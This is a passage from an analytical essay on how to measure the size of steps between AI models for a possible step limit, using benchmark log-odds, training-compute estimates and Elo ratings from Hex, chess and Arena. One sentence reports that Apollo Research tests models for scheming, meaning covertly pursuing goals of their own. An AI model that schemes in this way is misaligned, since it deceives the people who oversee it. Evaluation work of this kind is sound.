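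A step limit would usually apply to one developer's successive models, but the record holders come from different developers. OpenAI's models alone show the same reversal. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 18.8 points higher than GPT-5 Pro, a gain of 1.16 in log-odds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the revised test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 14.6 points higher, a gain of 2.10 in log-odds. A cap of 15 points would have ruled out only the first step, and a cap of 2 units of log-odds only the second.

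### What a score near zero hides

The last section's example used 20-step problems where one mistake spoils the answer. Models that got each step right 90%, 95% and 99% of the time solved 12%, 36% and 82% of them. On a test of 48 such problems, they would solve about 6, 17 and 39 on average.

Weaker models get nearly the same score on this test. A model that succeeds at 80% of steps would solve about half a problem out of 48 on average, and would score zero more often than not. At 50% per step, its chance of solving each problem would be about one in a million, so it would almost always score zero. The large improvement from 50% to 80% would therefore usually leave the score unchanged, while going from 95% to 99% would raise it by 46 percentage points.

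Converting scores to log-odds undoes this compression in principle. Raising the success rate per step from 50% to 80% moves the log-odds of solving a whole problem from −13.9 to −4.5, a larger change than all the progress recorded on Tier 4. But a tester would need about a million problems to expect one success from the weaker model, so nobody could measure that change from final answers.

Unlike the 20 equal steps in this example, the steps in a real problem vary widely in difficulty, and a model can notice a mistake and go back. Still, Tier 4 has produced similar results. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten extra times, and in one of those runs it solved a problem that no model had solved before. A single run would probably have scored zero on that problem, even though the model had some chance of solving it. The person who wrote another problem, which no model had solved, thought that models failed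 because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it, so they received no credit.

All-or-nothing grading can also give too much credit. Jay Pantone, a mathematician who wrote several of the problems, accepted two early solutions as valid but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have solved one problem using a 2011 preprint that the problem's author did not know about, which let the model skip much of the work. By contrast, Pantone said that GPT-6 Astra's solution to the last remaining problem, which he also wrote, was quite close to his own.

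### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Many researchers have reported that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow, with scores staying near zero up to a certain scale and then rising sharply. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the jump often comes from the metric. As with the 20-step problems, accuracy on whole answers can jump even though the chance of getting each token right rises smoothly. If the metric is instead the number of wrong tokens, the improvement is smooth.

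"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability depend on the metric, using arithmetic problems and models from the GPT-3 family. Accuracy on whole answers seemed to jump with scale. When the same outputs were scored by edit distance, the number of changes needed to correct an answer, the curve became smooth. With a larger set of test questions, even the smaller models scored above chance. The paper also examined claims of sudden abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of them came from two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only when the model ranks the right option first. Choosing a suitable metric also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any.

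Later work accepted that a harsh metric can make steady progress look like a jump, but found that replacing the metric does not always remove the jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their loss fell below a threshold, and the threshold remained under a continuous metric. Schaeffer and other co-authors argued in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how much probability a model gives to the listed wrong options, as well as to the right one. The irregular curves that Lourie and colleagues found on most tasks also suggest that scores are hard to predict.

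The top score on Tier 4 rose from 37.5% to 87.8% in three months. Suppose again that every problem has 20 equal steps. The scores would then imply that the error rate per step fell from 12.9% in July 2025 to 4.8% in March 2026, a factor of 2.7 in eight months, and then to 0.65% by June, a factor of 7.4 in three months. All-or-nothing grading of this simple kind therefore does not explain the jump, because the underlying error rate would also have started falling faster. The repaired problems explain some of the jump, and the change of developer may explain some more.

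A jump in fully correct answers can also matter in itself, because someone who needs a correct proof gains little from a model that gets 18 of 20 steps right. The dispute over metrics doesn't settle which of the two quantities better tracks how hard the new model's work is to check, which is what matters for a step limit.

### The ceiling

Models lose points they deserve when a question is faulty. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors, according to its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems, which mathematicians then reviewed one by one. The audit found errors in 42% of problems across all four tiers, and Epoch AI corrected or removed 19 of the 50 problems in Tier 4.

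If a correct answer could not have earned the point on any of those 19 problems, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original test. The real ceiling was probably higher, since correct answers may still have earned the point on some flawed problems. Log-odds are sensitive to the ceiling. GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 37.5% has log-odds of −0.51 if the ceiling is 100%. If the ceiling is 62%, the comparable figure is ln(37.5/24.5), or 0.43. The difference of 0.94 is larger than any of the table's four steps for the original version.

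Even on a test with no errors, a perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of a model's ability. According to LLM Reference, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% when Epoch AI ran it on 29 September 2026. Any later model can at best equal that score, however much better it is.

A harder test can separate such models, but scores on it may start near zero. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. Its log-odds are therefore 3.69 on Tier 4 and −3.50 on the harder test, and neither number is much help in predicting how far the next model will have moved. Indices that combine many overlapping benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, are meant to cover the gap between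 such tests.

### Sampling error on 41 problems

If the n problems on a test are a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, a score of p has a standard error of about √(p(1 − p)/n). For Gemini 3 Pro's 9 out of 48, this is 5.6 percentage points, and Epoch AI reports 19% ±6%. The standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)).

| Result | Standard error, points | Standard error, log-odds |
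|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 3 of 48 | 3.5 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 18 of 48 | 7.0 | 0.30 |
| Claude Fable 5, 36 of 41 | 5.1 | 0.48 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 40 of 41 | 2.4 | 1.01 |

GPT-6 Astra's score has the smallest error of the four in percentage points and the largest in log-odds. The slope of the log-odds curve is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a score of 50% and about 42 at 97.6%. The steeper slope makes small differences near the ceiling easier to see, but it enlarges differences due to chance by the same factor.

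On 41 problems, going from 20 correct answers to 21 adds 0.10 to the log-odds, while going from 39 to 40 adds 0.72. Small disagreements between sources therefore change the log-odds more when scores are near 0% or 100%. QbitAI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 90.2%, one problem more than Epoch AI and OpenAI do. Using QbitAI's score would cut the log-odds gain from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra from 1.71 to 1.46.

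The normal approximation behind these standard errors is poor this close to 100%. An exact 95% interval for a score of 40 out of 41 is 87.1% to 99.9%, which is 13 points wide and just includes Claude Fable 5's score. In log-odds, the interval is 1.9 to 7.4. Its width of 5.5 is nearly as large as the entire gain from o4-mini to GPT-6 Astra, which was 6.4.

All five steps within a single version of the test are smaller than twice their standard errors in both units, assuming the two models' results in each step are independent. The recorded scores do produce the two reversals, but they are too noisy to establish which step was really larger.

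Comparing models problem by problem can be more sensitive, because both attempted the same problems. Suppose GPT-6 Astra solved everything that Claude Fable 5 did and four problems more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model one time in eight. Some of the noise also comes from variation between runs of the same model. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but Epoch AI counted eight different problems in total, so it solved only four of them both times.

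Log-odds are undefined at 0% and 100%, because the formula divides by zero or takes the logarithm of zero. A common fix is to add half a success and half a failure to every result. The step from GPT-6 Astra's 40 correct answers out of 41 to GPT-6.1 Sol's 41 is then 1.12 in log-odds. Adding a whole success and a whole failure gives 0.72, so the size of the step depends heavily on an arbitrary choice. A perfect score on 41 problems is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above about 93%. Similarly, a model that solved none of the original 48 could have a true rate of up to 6%, about the same as the record at launch.

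Epoch AI would need about 470 problems of the same difficulty to measure GPT-6 Astra's log-odds as precisely as GPT-5.4 Pro's, and each problem takes an expert weeks to write.

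## GPT-4.5 and o1: more pretraining against reasoning training

OpenAI released GPT-4o, its main general-purpose model at the time, in May 2024, then made two successors in very different ways. For o1, released in December 2024, it used reinforcement learning to teach a model to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, it did much more *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. GPT-4.5 answers without reasoning first.

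Both steps start from the same model, so if two units rank them differently by more than chance, the units measure different things.

### The two steps in each unit

OpenAI has not published the training compute of any of the three models. Epoch AI estimated 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4o. It presumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, and that the reasoning training added between 1% and 30% to the base model's compute. For GPT-4.5, it estimated that OpenAI ran 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and large training runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the peak rate, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Training GPT-4.5 therefore took roughly 0.9 to 7 × 10²⁶ operations. The middle of that range (on a log scale) is 2.6 × 10²⁶, about 11.5 times the middle of the range for GPT-4o.

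The benchmark scores below come from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) and GPT-4.5 system card (2025). AIME is a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, and GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions. SimpleQA and PersonQA test factual knowledge. On Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote on answers from two anonymous models. The ECI values are from Epoch AI, as of September 2026.

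| Unit | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 | Larger step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-compute | 25.35 | 25.35 to 25.46 | 26.41 | GPT-4.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 36.7% | o1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.6% or 53.6% | 77.3% | 71.4% | o1 |
| SimpleQA | 38.2% | 47% | 62.5% | GPT-4.5 |
| PersonQA | 28% | 55% | 78% | GPT-4.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, March 2025 | lower | lower | first place | GPT-4.5 |
| ECI | 128.8 | 142.7 | 137.6 | o1 |
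| METR's agent tasks | lowest | highest | in between | o1 |

The AIME and ECI gaps between o1 and GPT-4.5 are better supported than the GPQA gap. The AIME gap is about three standard errors, even though the two 2024 exams have only 30 questions between them. The GPQA gap is 5.9 points on 198 questions, little more than one standard error, and OpenAI's two announcements give different scores for GPT-4o. The 90% intervals for ECI do not overlap (140.9 to 143.7 for o1, 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5), and Epoch AI's earlier version of the index ranks the two models in the same order.

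The size of the compute step is much less certain than its direction. Combining the extremes of the ranges, GPT-4.5's step is between 0.3 and 1.9 units of log-compute, while o1's is at most 0.11. Estimates of this kind rest mostly on secondhand reports about hardware and training duration. Epoch AI classes them in its database as speculative, which means 90% confidence that the true value is within a factor of 31, or 1.5 units, in either direction.

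On Chatbot Arena, the step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 was larger than the step from GPT-4o to o1. Sharma (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Becomes #1 on Chatbot Arena!*, reported that GPT-4.5 entered the leaderboard in first place after about 3,200 votes, so people rated it above o1. Because both steps start from GPT-4o, that order is enough to rank them, whatever GPT-4o's rating was.

The size of each step depends on which version of GPT-4o is the baseline, because OpenAI kept updating the model. Geekflare's *Is ChatGPT-4o Now the Best AI Model?* reported that the late March 2025 version rated 30 points above the January version and passed GPT-4.5, so the step from that version to GPT-4.5 is negative. The largest jump by a new leader up to that time was about 40 points, according to Sharma's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

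A step limit of half a unit of log-compute, roughly a threefold increase, would probably have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o1. A limit of 10 ECI points would have stopped o1, which gained 13.9, and allowed GPT-4.5, which gained 8.8. OpenAI's safety tests fit the ECI ranking better. GPT-4.5, the model the compute limit would have stopped, looked less dangerous than o1, scoring below it on most of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests whether models can scheme (covertly pursue goals of their own), also placed GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1.

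### What the tests and the votes measure

OpenAI used about ten times as much compute to train GPT-4.5 as GPT-4o, mostly on predicting text, and the resulting model answers many more factual questions correctly. The reasoning training for o1 added so little compute that log-compute barely changes, but it greatly improved a different set of skills.

OpenAI reports that o1 learned to notice its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try another approach when one failed. These skills help with the long calculations in AIME problems. They help less with SimpleQA questions, which test whether a model remembers a fact. o1 gained 9 points on SimpleQA, while GPT-4.5 gained 24. The pattern doesn't always hold, since o1 gained 27 points on PersonQA, another test of factual recall.

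Even a single benchmark can mix the two kinds of ability. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and only 8 in biology. A version with more biology questions would have shown a smaller gain from GPT-4o to o1.

OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query. Those win rates correspond to Elo gaps of about 50 to 95 points. In an earlier comparison, testers strongly preferred o1-preview, an early version of o1, to GPT-4o for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some language tasks. OpenAI attributes GPT-4.5's appeal to broader knowledge, better writing and a better sense of what people want. In its example, a user is upset about failing a test, and GPT-4.5 offers a few sympathetic words and asks whether the user wants to talk or be distracted. Another model might give a long list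 of advice.

GPT-4.5 also came first when Chatbot Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers, so style in that narrow sense does not seem to explain the result. It also led the mathematics category, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 dominates multiple categories on Chatbot Arena*, although o1 had scored twice as high on AIME. Perhaps most users ask mathematics questions that both models can answer, or can't tell when an answer to a hard one is wrong.

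Elo ratings from another pool favour o1. OpenAI simulated programming contests on the site Codeforces and rated GPT-4o at 808 and o1 at 1673 against human competitors. The 865-point gap implies odds of about 145 to 1 that o1 would beat GPT-4o. A step limit stated in Elo points would therefore need to specify which pool the ratings come from.

Epoch AI leaves Elo-style tests like these out of ECI because it requires scores between 0 and 1. The lead o1 has on ECI depends partly on that exclusion and on how many of the index's benchmarks resemble AIME rather than SimpleQA.

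There may be more than the "two axes of intelligence" that OpenAI describes, pretraining and reasoning, because reasoning training improved some kinds of reasoning much more than others. Epoch AI's *o1* lists o1 at 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, against 57% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning puzzles, o1 scored 40% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41%. ARC Prize, which runs a competition based on abstract visual puzzles, also found only modest scores for o1 and asked why they were so far from its results on the AIME mathematics exam.

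### What counts as training compute

The log-compute figures above count every operation in the final training of each model, including the base model. Counting only pretraining is also reasonable, and would make the step from GPT-4o to o1 zero. Epoch AI includes pretrained base models in a model's total but records fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) in a separate column, so readers of its database have to decide whether to add the two.

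Unlike pretraining, reinforcement learning spends much of its computation generating attempts at problems, many of which fail. The usual estimate of 6ND operations does not include this computation.

*Synthetic data*, meaning training text that another model wrote, raises a similar question. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 partly on data derived from smaller models. A large model can also write text for a smaller one, or the smaller one can learn to imitate the larger one's outputs, which researchers call *distillation*. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) asks whether the smaller model's training compute should then include the compute used to train the larger one.

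Whether the teacher's compute is counted can matter as much as the entire GPT-4.5 step. Suppose a student model with N parameters learns from D tokens written by a teacher with ten times as many parameters. Training the student takes 6ND operations. The teacher uses about two operations per parameter to write each token, so writing all D tokens takes another 20ND. If the teacher itself trained on D tokens, that took 60ND.

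| Operations counted | Total | Log-compute relative to the student alone |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6ND | 0 |
| Also writing the data | 26ND | 0.64 |
| Also training the teacher | 86ND | 1.16 |

A developer would normally use one teacher for several students, and dividing its cost among them would require yet another rule.

A compute estimate also depends on the number format of the operations it counts. A commenter on the essay *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* estimated GPT-4.5's pretraining at 3 × 10²⁶ operations in a 16-bit format, or 6 × 10²⁶ in an 8-bit format that the same chips process twice as fast. The two figures differ by 0.3 orders of magnitude for the same amount of chip time. Epoch AI does not adjust for number format, and it leaves out experimental runs, which can use more compute than the final one.

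Measured in effective compute, the gain from o1's reasoning training depends heavily on the benchmark. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, modelled the log-odds of a benchmark score as a linear function of log-compute. If that relationship also holds for these benchmarks, GPT-4.5's gains show how much the log-odds on each one rise with extra pretraining, and we can use that rate to calculate how much pretraining would have matched o1.

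| Test | Log-odds gained by o1 | Log-odds gained by GPT-4.5 | Pretraining needed to match o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.36 | 0.99 | about 2 times GPT-4o's |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.08 | 0.77 | about 30 times |
| AIME 2024 | 3.34 | 1.73 | about 110 times |

These multiples are rough because they rest on the uncertain figure of 11.5 for GPT-4.5 and on one pair of models. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training cut the pretraining needed for a given performance by a factor of about 10, but warns that the number depends on the benchmark. So o1 could be either the larger or the smaller step in effective compute.

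Regulators who set a fixed compute threshold also have to settle these questions. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its "cumulative" training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that this wording would have to be read quite broadly to cover reasoning models' gains. A US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used a threshold of 10²⁶. On the estimates above, that threshold would probably have covered GPT-4.5 but not o1, which used at most about 6.5 × 10²⁵.

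### Thinking time

Training compute does not include the computation a model uses when it answers. OpenAI found that o1's accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem. In December 2024, OpenAI added an option that lets developers set how long o1 thinks (OpenAI, 2024). A tester who chooses a lower setting would therefore expect a smaller gain over GPT-4o, although the trained model is the same.

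OpenAI's published benchmark scores for o1 mostly use the maximum setting. At lower settings, o1's lead over GPT-4.5 is much more secure on AIME than on GPQA, because o1 would have to lose half its score on AIME before GPT-4.5's gain became the larger one, but only 6 points on GPQA. The early version, o1-preview, scored lower than o1 but still beat GPT-4.5 on both tests, with 44.6% on AIME and 73.3% on GPQA.

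OpenAI also varied the amount of computation by sampling 64 answers to each question and taking the most common one.

| Test | Answers per question | GPT-4o | o1 | Step in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 1 | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 13.4% | 83.3% | 69.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 26.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 56.1% | 78.0% | 21.9 |

The extra answers make the step to o1 larger on AIME and smaller on GPQA. They add only 4 points to GPT-4o's AIME score, which suggests that GPT-4.5 could not have matched o1 there just by answering many times.

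o1 reached 93% on AIME when it generated 1,000 answers per question and a separately trained scorer chose among them. That is a gain of about 1.5 in log-odds over a single answer, nearly as much as the 1.73 that GPT-4.5 gained from roughly ten times GPT-4o's training compute. Scores varied even more for a version of o1 with extra training in programming. On the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, it scored 156 points when it submitted 50 of its attempts at random, 213 when it chose the 50 carefully, and 362, above the gold-medal threshold, when it could submit 10,000.

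Adding thinking time to training compute would not solve the problem, because the total would depend on how much people use the model. A step limit based on scores could instead set a fixed thinking budget per question. But newer models may think more efficiently. The released o1 used 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview on average, so if more thinking helps, the step between them is larger when both have the same budget than when each uses its usual amount. The budget of the older model that checks the new one matters too, since giving it more time may narrow the gap between them.

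### Pretraining compute and capability after GPT-4.5

Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Fortune (2025) reported that early users said it was worse than o1 at mathematics, coding and logic. *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* treats its reception as a sign that pretraining had reached diminishing returns. The commenter who estimated GPT-4.5's compute replied that it looked weak only beside recent models, some of which used perhaps a third as much compute. The commenter added that the effect of a threefold increase is little evidence of what a hundredfold increase would do.

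ECI supports part of that reply. GPT-4.5 scored about 2 points above Epoch AI's trend for leading models without reasoning training, so more pretraining was still producing the usual gains. But that trend rose by only 6 points a year, while the trend for leading reasoning models has risen by 14.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of leading models to training compute. Their data end in March 2025, and GPT-4.5 is the best model in the final period, so the sample appears to leave out o1. They also found that one developer's models could differ about 40-fold in how efficiently they turned compute into benchmark scores. That is 1.6 units of log-compute, more than the estimated step from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5.

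OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 still has an ECI of 150, 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. Log-compute and ECI therefore probably rank the two models in opposite orders, as well as giving different sizes for the steps between models.

There are other causes besides reasoning training. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2025, had no reasoning training. By the same commenter's estimates, it used about a hundredth of GPT-4.5's pretraining compute, yet it has an ECI of 140.6. The two models' intervals overlap, so Kimi K2 may not be better than GPT-4.5, but it at least came close.

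The gap was wider by April 2026, when Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with an ECI of 145. As the name indicates, it uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Caputo cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens for all the text in the world that could serve as training data. One pass over all of it would take this model 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10¹⁴), or 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations, about a fiftieth of the estimate for GPT-4.5. (This leaves out reinforcement learning and the cost of any larger model that helped to train it.)

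Developers held back on pretraining partly for economic reasons. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that companies lacked the computing resources to scale it up while also running experiments and serving users. Epoch AI adds that competition left OpenAI too little time to apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch expected compute to matter more again once reinforcement learning became a large part of the budget, and forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

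That growth also makes it more important whether people count training done after pretraining. Before reasoning models, this later training typically took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, so leaving it out lowered log-compute by only 0.004. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase it tenfold every four months. At that rate it would match pretraining in eight months, and leaving it out would lower log-compute by 0.30.

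## Elo in board games and on a public chatbot leaderboard

Elo works best in board games, where playing well and winning are almost the same thing. Researchers can also measure a game-playing program's training compute exactly, so they can compare Elo with log-compute cleanly.

### Elo against compute in Hex

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the players' strength. Jones trained about 200 neural networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns a game by playing against itself. Saving copies during training produced 2,800 agents with known compute. Each pair of agents for a given board size played 1,024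 games, and each agent moved first in half of them. Jones set zero on the Elo scale to the level of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

With very little compute, agents play at random, and extra compute doesn't raise their Elo. Past a certain point, the best agents gain about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until they reach perfect play and their Elo stops rising. The next table applies Jones's fitted curve to three tenfold increases, each equal to one unit of log-compute.

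| Board | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations | 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 270 points | 0 | 0 |
| 8×8 | 510 | 190 | 0 |
| 9×9 | 510 | 510 | 110 |

On the sloping part of the curve, Elo rises linearly with log-compute, so any two steps rank the same in either unit. The rankings differ only once a step reaches perfect play, which takes about seven times as much compute for each increase in board size. Perfect play is a limit on ability itself, unlike a benchmark's ceiling, because nobody can be better at Hex than a perfect player.

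Jones summarises the slope by saying that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time, and compares this with a toy game. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws is twice as likely to hold the highest, so it wins exactly two thirds of the time. The odds of winning the toy game equal the ratio of compute, which gives 400 Elo points per tenfold increase. The measured slope of 500 is somewhat steeper and implies that an agent with twice the compute wins about 70% of games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago.

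An agent's rating also depends on how far it searches ahead during a game. Jones found that ten times more training compute could replace about 15 times more compute during play. A Hex rating therefore applies to an agent with a particular search budget, much as o1's scores apply to a model with a particular thinking time.

### Draws between chess engines

Chess games can end in a draw, unlike games of Hex. A draw counts as half a win, so frequent draws pull both players' scores towards 50% and their ratings towards each other. Suppose engine A plays 100 games against engine B, winning 10, losing 2 and drawing 88. Its score is 54%, which corresponds to a gap of 28 Elo points. Without the draws, its 10 wins and 2 losses would correspond to a gap of 280 points.

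The best chess engines almost never make a losing mistake, so they draw nearly all their games with each other from the normal starting position. As Lewis explains in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, tournament organisers therefore start games from positions that already favour one side, and the better engine more often wins from the stronger side or draws from the weaker one. If such openings cut the draws between A and B from 88 to 40 and A still won five sixths of the other games, A would score 70% and the gap would be 147 Elo points, five times as large as before, although neither engine had changed.

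Elo gains between generations of engines may therefore be shrinking because more games end in draws, not because progress is slowing. Lewis wonders whether games from unbalanced positions measure another aspect of chess ability or are no longer really chess, since the engines would never have reached those positions on their own.

### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, rates chatbots in much the same way, counting each public vote between two anonymous answers as a game. AI developers care a great deal about the results. By June 2026, Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

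Arena at first updated its ratings after every vote, as chess federations do after games, but now fits all the votes together. According to *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024), running updates adapt when the mix of votes changes but keep fluctuating, while a joint fit converges to the true values if such values exist.

The joint fit uses the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each model i a positive strength πᵢ and assumes that

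P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ).

Defining a model's rating as 400·log₁₀ π plus a constant turns this into the Elo formula. The fitting program finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, each model's predicted wins against the opponents it faced equal its actual wins, counting a tie as half a win.

The constant added to every Elo rating is arbitrary. Jones chose it so that perfect play is rated 0, while Arena's leading text models are currently rated around 1500. Adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the gaps between models or the predicted results. The choice of constant therefore doesn't affect a cap on the size of a rating increase, but it would affect a rule requiring new checks at a rating of 1500.

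Some sets of votes have no single best fit. If a model won every vote, raising its estimated strength would always improve the fit, so its rating would have no finite value. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, notes that there is also no single best fit if the models fall into two groups that are never compared with each other.

### How the choice of rivals changes a step

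If one number per model explained all the results, adding or removing rivals would change the precision of the estimated gap between two models, but not the true gap. Rock-paper-scissors is the extreme case where one number explains nothing. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and a third scissors, all three would get the same rating, even though the result of every game between two of them is certain.

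Milder failures can reverse the ranking of two steps. Suppose an old model W is rated 1000 and a strong model S is rated 1400. A developer has two possible successors to W. X beats W 90% of the time and S 30% of the time, while Y beats W 80% of the time and S 40%.

Judged against W alone, X has odds of 9 to 1, which puts it 382 points above W, and Y has odds of 4 to 1, which puts it 241 points above. Judged against S alone, X is 147 points below S and Y is 70 below. Since S is 400 points above W, this puts X 253 points above W and Y 330 above. The step up from W is therefore larger for X in the first case and for Y in the second.

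No single rating fits both of X's results. At a rating of 1382, the formula predicts that X would beat S 47% of the time, but X actually wins 30% of the time. At a rating of 1241, Y would be expected to beat S 29% of the time, but it actually wins 40%. A rating fitted to both results is a compromise that depends on how many games each successor plays against each rival. The figures below keep the ratings of W and S fixed.

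| Share of games against W | Step from W to X | Step from W to Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 382 | 241 |
| 75% | 327 | 271 |
| 50% | 296 | 296 |
| 25% | 272 | 315 |
| 0% | 253 | 330 |

A cap of 300 points would forbid only X if most games were against W, and it would forbid only Y if most were against S. If the games were evenly split, it would forbid neither. Both steps start from W, so the reversal means that doing well against W and doing well against S are partly different abilities.

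Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to votes from common matchups and more to votes from rare ones, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. This corrects for how often Arena picks each rival, but scores still depend on which rivals are in the pool. In the example, weighting W and S equally would give 296 points for both steps, however many games each successor had played against each rival. But if a second model exactly like S joined the pool and all three rivals counted equally, X's step would fall to 280 points and Y's would rise to 309.

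Even Hex ratings show some sign of this. Jones worried that a single number might not capture each agent's results, and so also rated every agent against one top agent. These ratings rose 600 points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 510 when the whole pool was used. Some of that difference may be noise, because the weakest agents almost never beat the top one and even 64,000 games each were too few to measure their ratings well. Jones concluded that the overall pattern was the same. But a tenfold increase in compute would exceed a 550-point cap if agents were rated against the top agent, and stay under it if they were rated against the whole pool.

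### Gaps by kind of prompt

Arena publishes separate ratings for different kinds of prompt, and the gaps between models vary widely across them. In November 2025 it introduced a category for expert-level prompts, which make up 5.5% of all prompts. Arena's *Studying the Frontier* compared ratings on expert and general prompts, using data from 1 December 2025.

| Model | General prompts | Expert prompts |
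|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1460 | 1545 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1465 | 1440 |

The two models scored about the same on general prompts, but Claude Opus 4.5 was 105 points ahead on expert prompts, which corresponds to winning about 65% of votes.

In the same data, the rating gain between a developer's older and newer models depends on the kind of prompt. Grok 4 rated 22 points higher on expert prompts than on general ones, but its successor, Grok 4.1, rated 25 points lower on them, so the gain between the two models was 47 points smaller on expert prompts. Among Anthropic's models, Claude 3 Opus and the Claude 3.5 models rated 5 to 15 points lower on expert prompts than on general ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 rated 85 points higher, so the gain from the older models to the newer one was 90 to 100 points larger on expert prompts.

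Arena's separate leaderboards differ even more. ITHome's *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the ratings for the week of 5 to 11 October 2026. On the text leaderboard, first place led sixteenth by 37 points, so the top model would beat the sixteenth only about 55% of the time. On the leaderboard for building web pages, first place led sixteenth by 176 points, which implies a win rate of about 73%. ITHome warns against comparing scores across leaderboards.

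All the leading models can probably answer many of the text leaderboard's prompts well. Votes on those prompts would depend on taste or chance, and the rating gaps would shrink, much as they do when chess engines draw. Claude Fable 5 led FrontierMath Tier 4 in June 2026, but its text rating was 1504, the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Arena had listed four months earlier. The difference between the two ratings has a margin of error of about 5 points.

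From one model to the next, ratings can also rise in one category and fall in another. GPT-6.1 Sol rated 3 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in coding, well within the margin of error, but 31 points lower in building web pages, a difference that exceeds the margin of error.

Since May 2026, Arena has counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into battles partway through. These chats involve longer and harder prompts. Arena uses only the votes that pick a winner, which should widen the rating gaps a little, as fewer draws do in chess. Arena also found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the chat, so it added terms to the fit to remove both effects.

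### Style and factual accuracy

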